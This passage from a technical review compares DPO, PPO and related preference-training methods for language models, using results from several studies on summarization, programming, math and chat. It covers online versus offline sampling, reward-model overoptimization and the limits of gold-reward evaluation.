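One possible explanation is coverage, since an online run includes a wider range of answers than a fixed dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Using the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, the answers, labels and loss were all the same, but on most datasets the model did little better than with ordinary offline training.

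The order of the answers matters because an online run always trains on answers the model is currently likely to write. After shuffling, an answer from late in the run may come up at the start, when the model would almost never write it. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers only need to be roughly up to date. On Chatbot Arena, however, offline training on shuffled data came close to online training.

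Another possible explanation is that the answers in the original pairs were too poor. Tang and colleagues therefore took both answers in each pair from a model that had finished online training, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these much better answers hardly improved on the SFT model. They also tried pairs from different stages of online training:

| Pairs for offline training | Result |
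|---|---|
| Original answers | The offline baseline |
| All pairs from an online run, in order | Same as online training |
| The same pairs, shuffled | Little better than the baseline, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Both answers from step 4,000 of online training | Barely better than the SFT model |
| One answer from step 800, one from step 4,000 | Worse than with an SFT answer in each pair |
| One answer from the SFT model, one from step 800 | About as good as the baseline, depending on the dataset |

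The closeness of the training answers to the starting model's own mattered more than their quality. This agrees better with Ivison and colleagues, who found that strong models' answers were no more useful to DPO than weaker models' answers, than with Pan and colleagues, who considered the quality of the preferred answers most important. It also means that the 2023 TL;DR experiment was close to the best case for offline training, because its pairs came from a model much like the one being trained. But the offline baseline of Tang and colleagues had the same advantage, because they had fine-tuned the SFT model on both answers in every pair, and online training still beat it.

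Neither the choice of loss nor the size of the language model fully explained online training's lead. Online training kept that lead with a simpler loss that only imitates the preferred answer, except on Chatbot Arena. The lead shrank only slowly as the model grew to 11 billion parameters.

#### Ranking answers and writing them

When used as classifiers on the preference data, the offline models ranked 60% to 70% of pairs correctly. The online models ranked fewer than half correctly, even though they wrote better answers. Among the offline models, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The lower accuracy of DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence about how well a DPO model writes.

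#### What this means for PPO

None of these runs used PPO. Tang and colleagues left it out because it has no natural offline version and because they wanted to avoid the complications of training a value model. Their experiments therefore isolate the effect of sampling. PPO also samples online, so it should benefit too, but its noisy updates and value model could cancel some or all of that benefit. This could explain why PPO lost in the movie-review experiment despite sampling online.

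DPO can also benefit from training on new samples. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), versions of DPO that did this in rounds reached a higher gold reward and a better reward-KL frontier than offline DPO, even though offline DPO had trained on more of the original data than the first round used.

### PPO against DPO under a gold reward

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares PPO with DPO. Both were baselines for the researchers' own new method, so they had no obvious reason to favor either. They built on the PPO code of Huang and colleagues, which makes the implementation faults of earlier PPO runs less of a concern.

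The gold model was Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that was then the best of its size on RewardBench. For each task, the SFT model generated 278,496 pairs of answers and the gold model labeled them. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer higher than the reference answer. Alpaca is a set of short chatbot requests.

| Task and model | SFT model | DPO | PPO |
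|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) |
| Alpaca, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| Alpaca, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% |

Each method won three times. The first row is the most reliable because it is the only comparison that Ackermann and colleagues repeated, with three random seeds. PPO led by 19 points there, and the standard deviation between seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 0.7 for DPO.

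The other rows come from single runs, and the result for Pythia 2.8B looks suspicious. PPO scored 16 points lower than it had with the smaller Pythia model, although it started from a better SFT model. Huang and colleagues, however, had found that PPO was stronger and more dependable at larger sizes. A bad seed or an unsuitable KL coefficient seems more likely than a real disadvantage of PPO at this size.

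With Pythia 6.9B, Ackermann and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO instead of PPO. To save memory, they gave GRPO a reward model based on Pythia 1B, which was much smaller than the language model. DPO won by five points, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' theory that DPO has an advantage when the reward model is too weak. This row is the closest in model size to the 2023 TL;DR comparison and shows a similar result, but the different algorithm and small reward model make it a poor replication.

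#### Unequal samples and tuning

DPO was trained on 100,000 samples, only part of the labeled data. PPO generated 300,000 answers during training, and its reward model was trained on more labeled pairs than DPO was. Ackermann and colleagues call the comparison "superficially unfair", but DPO did worse when they trained it on the full dataset. They didn't find out why. Possible causes include overfitting and a learning rate too high for a long run.

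Ackermann and colleagues gave DPO an advantage in tuning. They tried four values of $\beta$ for DPO on TL;DR with Pythia 1B and kept the best, 0.1, but used the default of 0.05 for PPO with both smaller Pythia models. A later test on Pythia 1B showed that 0.03 would have given PPO a higher gold score, so its 19-point lead there may be too low. They also used the DPO value chosen on TL;DR for Alpaca, which might be why DPO gained nothing on Alpaca with Pythia 1B.

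Results from their own method suggest that PPO could be improved further. The method retrains the reward model during the run, giving more weight to pairs the current model would be likely to write, and needs no new labels. It also measures the KL penalty against the model from the most recent stage of training instead of the SFT model. With three stages, this version of PPO beat DPO in all six rows, including 75.4% to 64.8% for Pythia 2.8B.

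Much of the improvement seems to come from relaxing the KL penalty. In a separate test on Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the penalty's reference point without retraining the reward model raised PPO's win rate to 67.5%. Lowering the KL coefficient also helped, but less than the full method. With a moving reference, PPO no longer solves the same problem as DPO, which was already true of the best PPO of Xu and colleagues.

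The amount of data also affected the ranking. DPO did better than the online methods with few labeled pairs, but worse with more. Shi and colleagues found that explicit reward models had the advantage when data was scarce, but they measured how well the reward ranked answers, while Ackermann and colleagues measured the results of training against it. Both findings could be true, because a proxy fitted to few labels may rank ordinary answers quite well and still have errors that PPO exploits.

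### DPO overoptimizes without a reward model

The decline of DPO in longer runs has the same shape as PPO's overoptimization, even though DPO has no separate proxy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of $\beta$ for each. They used GPT-4's comparisons with the human-written summaries in place of a gold reward model, so the biases of GPT-4 judges apply here.

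Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. When $\beta$ was small, the models often did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the larger ones were less affected. IPO declined less than DPO, presumably because its loss targets a fixed margin. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

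These curves make any comparison with a single DPO run hard to interpret. The 2023 DPO results on TL;DR came from a single high value of $\beta$, 0.5, which would have guarded against overoptimization but might have kept the model from reaching its peak performance. Xu and colleagues trained their dialogue model for two epochs with a lower $\beta$ of 0.1. If dialogue follows the same pattern as TL;DR, that model may have passed its peak. A fair comparison would use the best checkpoint of each method, chosen on held-out prompts.

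When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied the length penalty of Park and colleagues to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its win rate still rose and then fell, so length can't be the only thing that DPO overdoes. The weaker models relied most on length, which explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards.

#### Why DPO drifts

Preference pairs leave the probabilities of unseen answers largely undetermined, as in the three-answer example of Xu and colleagues. In a small test, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the training data. The test shows how DPO goes wrong, but the researchers didn't run PPO on the same problem, so it doesn't show that PPO would do better.

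They also explain why preferred answers become less likely during DPO training. If the reference model has already learned to write answers like the preferred ones, averaging over preferred answers is about the same as averaging over the reference model's own samples. The average log ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}\;\approx\;-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big),$$

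which can't be positive and has to fall when the model moves away from the reference. In their runs, win rates at first rose as this average fell, and dropped only later. A moderate fall is therefore a normal part of DPO training on such data and not in itself a sign of damage.

### Limits of a gold reward

A gold reward model makes true reward easy to measure by standing in for human preferences, and one result is that the labels can be free of noise. Suppose one answer's true reward is one point higher than another's. People who follow the Bradley–Terry model would prefer it 73% of the time, and the DPO loss on many such labels is lowest at an implicit reward margin of 1. If the gold model prefers it every time, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model keeps drifting until training ends. The score differences of a reward model trained on these labels grow in the same way,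 which weakens PPO's KL penalty relative to the reward. But PPO can offset this by rescaling the rewards or by holding the divergence at a target, as in the movie-review experiment. Noise-free labels could therefore affect the two methods differently.

The design may also favor methods with an explicit reward model. A neural network can probably imitate another neural network more easily than it can imitate people, especially if both come from the same family. Tang and colleagues used gold and proxy models from the same family and trained them on the same pairs of answers. This brings their experiment closer to the case Shi and colleagues describe in which the reward model can express the true reward, where reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO. Making the gold model larger reduces this advantage but may not remove it. Gao and colleagues mention the correlation between reward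 models as a reason their results might not transfer to real preferences.

The results cannot reveal an error that the gold and proxy models share. Gao and colleagues describe a proxy that learns to reward length because longer answers in its training data were usually better, and keeps rewarding it when the extra text no longer helps. The gold score then falls, which reveals the error, unless the gold model also learned to favor length from human labels. In that case the gold score keeps rising, and whichever method writes more looks better. A gold reward removes GPT-4 from the comparison, but researchers still need to check response lengths.

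The gold model can also score a bad summary above a good one. In one example from Ackermann and colleagues, a post says that the writer's dog has probably eaten a bar of chocolate but is acting fine. The DPO summary says the writer left the chocolate out for the dog and adds, "She's not acting like she's acting normally." The gold model scored it −9.75, well above the accurate human-written summary at −12.7. To check their results, Ackermann and colleagues repeated part of the study with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge. PPO again improved greatly on the SFT model, but they did not include DPO in that check.

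## Did summarization and other short tasks hide differences?

Using a gold reward model changes how the summaries are scored, but the models still only write summaries. The early comparisons used similar tasks, and these may have been poor tests for distinguishing a strong method from a weak one.

The tasks in the early comparisons called for short answers. Huang and colleagues found that the human-written reference summaries in the TL;DR data have at most 48 tokens. Summaries in the preference pairs can run to 169 tokens, but their median length is about 30. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested only conversations with one question and one reply. None of their models had more than about six billion parameters. Outside the movie-review task, outputs were scored only by preference, and no task had a right answer in the way that a math problem does.

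Researchers had good reasons to use TL;DR. It was already a test task in 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used it together with CNN/Daily Mail, and the human labels were public. Training on it also takes little compute. According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), a DPO run on TL;DR with a model of 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters takes one to two hours on four GPUs. Huang and colleagues add that a short summary is much easier to judge than 800 lines of generated code. Because runs took little compute, they could repeat each PPO experiment with four random seeds, which few groups had the resources to do on harder tasks.

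### What a short task might conceal

PPO can find good answers that are missing from the preference data, but this helps only if good answers are rare. Suppose a model's summary beats the human-written one in 30% of attempts. Five attempts will include at least one such summary 83% of the time, so a fixed dataset of sampled summaries will contain plenty of good ones. If the model solves a programming problem in 1% of attempts, five attempts will include a correct program only 5% of the time.

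The TL;DR pairs also came from a model much like the one being trained, so DPO avoided the mismatch between data and model that usually hurts it. When two models both write fluent, accurate summaries, the judge can compare little except style. A method that learned style faster but damaged the model's ability to program would therefore rank first on a summarization test.

Swamy and colleagues tested part of this argument by making summarization shorter. They had GPT-4o write pairs of two-word summaries, rank them and judge the results. Adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO raised the win rate by only about one point. On ordinary TL;DR summaries, online DPO had beaten offline DPO by 10 to 12 points, although there it started from the SFT model. Their explanation is that with only two words, writing a good summary is hardly more difficult than recognizing one, so a separate reward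 model adds little. They expect larger gaps in long conversations and in tasks where a model acts as an agent, but tested neither.

The reward matters as well as length. In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues kept summaries at their usual length but rewarded them by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the human-written summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. Online training again gave no improvement. An extra pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models had room to improve. Online training probably didn't help because a reward model can't judge ROUGE-L well for a new post without seeing the human-written summary.

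These experiments are evidence against the idea that TL;DR is too short a task to distinguish two methods. A gap of 10 to 12 points is large, and PPO led DPO by 19 points on TL;DR in the most reliable of Ackermann and colleagues' comparisons. A big PPO advantage in the 2023 runs could therefore have shown up on TL;DR, though the task could not measure how the two methods affect other abilities.

### Programming

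Xu and colleagues found the largest gap between DPO and PPO in competitive programming. On CodeContest, their 34-billion-parameter Code Llama models wrote 1,000 Python programs per problem. The tests printed in the problem description were used to choose ten of these, which then faced hidden tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
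| SFT model | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 22.4 |

PPO trained directly on the test results, so a weak reward model couldn't limit its performance. Iterative DPO used the test results too, to label its preference pairs, but offline DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. The experiment therefore compares how well the methods use a nearly perfect checker, while the 2023 experiments compared how well they learn from human preferences.

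#### Does zero mean that DPO can't program?

The SFT model solved about 15% of the test problems and the DPO model scored zero, so DPO training destroyed an ability the model already had. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote many "meaningless code snippets" after one epoch.

They stopped DPO after that epoch because its performance had worsened. They ran PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation problems. If they had applied the same rule to DPO and counted the starting model as a candidate, they would have kept that model and reported about 15%. The zero is best read as the result of a failed run. It shows that DPO can fail badly on such data, but it is a poor estimate of what DPO can achieve with careful tuning.

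A single failed run doesn't explain everything, because iterative DPO also did worse than the SFT model. The same happened on APPS, the other programming dataset. Xu and colleagues give APPS results for three levels of difficulty. Weighting introductory, interview and competition problems 1 to 3 to 1 reproduces the overall 15.1% that they report for PPO at 13 billion parameters. With the same weights, the percentages solved within five attempts are:

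| Code Llama size | SFT model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 11.2 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| 13B | 12.7 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| 34B | 14.6 | 13.2 | 21.5 |

The preference pairs used in iterative DPO may partly explain its poor results. When none of the five programs sampled for a problem was correct, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Even the largest SFT model solved only about 15% of the test problems in five attempts. If the training problems were similarly hard for it, most pairs matched a dataset solution with one of the model's incorrect programs. DPO could then lower its loss by learning to distinguish the dataset's coding style from the model's, without learning what makes a program correct.

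PPO didn't improve the 7B model either. Its advantage over the SFT model appeared at 13B and grew at 34B, probably because a stronger model finds more correct programs to learn from. So even if the early comparisons had included programming, they might have missed PPO's benefit because they used models of up to six billion parameters.

### Results by skill

Ivison and colleagues' test is closer to the 2023 setup because their PPO runs used learned reward models and their preference data covered general requests. PPO had a small average lead, which the table breaks down by skill and preference dataset as PPO's score minus DPO's. Nectar is a synthetic dataset, and the StackExchange pairs come from a question-and-answer website.

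| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

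Coding is the only skill in which PPO beat DPO on all five datasets. If the methods were equally good at coding, a difference this consistent would show up in a paired test about one time in twenty. The coding benchmarks run the programs, so a judge's preferences can't explain PPO's lead.

More than half of the 2.9-point gap between PPO and DPO in coding comes from DPO making the model worse. The SFT model scored 45.1, and the average was 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. A summarization test would miss this kind of damage. The drop is also far smaller than the collapse on CodeContest, which suggests that much of the 22-point gap there comes from the test-based reward and the failed DPO run.

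The other differences depend heavily on the dataset. Without Nectar, PPO's average lead in reasoning falls from 1.3 points to 0.3. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO lowered the safety score by 24 points and PPO lowered it by 12. DPO scored higher than PPO on truthfulness with four datasets and lower with UltraFeedback.

DPO and PPO were practically tied on instruction following, the skill closest to what the 2023 dialogue test measured. Someone who had tested only this skill would have concluded that the choice between them didn't matter.

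### Rankings across model sizes

The ranking of training methods can also change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with eight methods, using the same code and training problems throughout. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and the preference pairs came from the models' own answers. Li then tested the models on new GSM8K questions and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

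The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the main methods. KTO is a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. SGRPO is a variant of GRPO and the strongest online method in the study.

| | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 27.0 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 26.5 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 26.6 |
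| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 26.7 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | 26.6 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of these methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH. With 5,000 MATH problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking on MATH is mostly noise.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that harder math makes the methods equal, because none of these models trained on MATH, and they might well have differed there if they had. On three general reasoning benchmarks, all the trained models stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's average, so there was hardly any training effect to compare.

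#### Why the order reversed

As model size increased from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from last place to first, and DPO went from five points behind supervised fine-tuning to seven points ahead. Part of this reversal is an evaluation artifact. The main GSM8K score counts an answer only if it is in the required format, while a more flexible score accepts the number anywhere in the text. At 7B, the flexible score was 3.9 points higher than the strict one for supervised fine-tuning and 4.9 points lower for SimPO, so SimPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks from 9.4 points with strict scoring to about 0.6 with flexible scoring. Flexible scoring makes mistakes too, so the real difference in mathematical ability is probably somewhere in between.

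Format mattered even more at 3B, where the original model got 62.9% of GSM8K questions right with flexible scoring and 10.7% with strict scoring. Using questions with checkable answers removes the judge's taste from a comparison, but scores can still depend on how a model presents its answers.

The study provides less evidence about PPO than about the other methods. SGRPO has no value model, and Li ran it without a KL penalty, so it didn't solve the optimization problem that DPO and PPO share. Li also had no online results above 1.5B. Up to that size, the results resemble PPO's on APPS. SGRPO was slightly behind DPO at 0.5B and nine points ahead at 1.5B. Li suggests that the 1.5B model was good enough to find correct solutions by itself.

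The 7B results have other limits. Li used a single family of models and trained the 7B ones with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA made little difference at 3B, but Li couldn't check this at 7B. A software fault had also made supposedly independent runs identical. Li repeated the affected runs at 1.5B and some of those at 3B, but none at 7B.

Training a 0.5B model with CISPO, another GRPO variant in the study, lowered its GSM8K score from 19.6% to 0.15%. Li calls this a pathological failure and doesn't count it against online training in general. DPO's zero on CodeContest should be treated the same way.

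*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs. Li points out that it used only one model size, so it couldn't have detected reversals like these.

### How far a ranking carries

The advantage of training on fresh answers holds across tasks more consistently than the ranking of particular algorithms does. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO on both math and open-ended chat, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. During training, a program checked the math answers and a reward model scored the chat answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged answers on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (with length control) and Arena-Hard.

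| | Before training | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 32.0 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 59.1 |

Both online methods beat offline DPO on every test, even though the offline pairs came from the starting model. The gap was far larger in chat than in math, whereas we would expect the reverse if preference judgments hid differences that checkable answers reveal. Some of the chat gap may arise because the reward model and the judge rate the same kinds of responses highly.

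DPO also did as well as GRPO in math once it trained on fresh answers, even when these were generated only every 100 steps. So the failure of iterative DPO in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments doesn't extend to all tasks with checkable answers. The ranking of online DPO and GRPO is less stable. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4.

PPO's advantages over offline DPO don't carry over reliably from one language model to another, even on the same tests. Ivison and colleagues repeated their UltraFeedback comparison with Llama 3 8B instead of the Llama 2 13B model, again using a reward model as large as the language model. PPO's lead in coding shrank from 1.8 points to 0.3, its lead in instruction following grew from 1.6 to 5.6, and its 2.2-point lead in truthfulness became a 1.8-point deficit. PPO's overall average was still 0.8 points higher.

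DPO's four-point lead on TL;DR is therefore weak evidence about programming, math or much larger models. Likewise, PPO's success in programming doesn't show that a better PPO run would have won on TL;DR in 2023. Testing that would require a new comparison on TL;DR with both methods well tuned.
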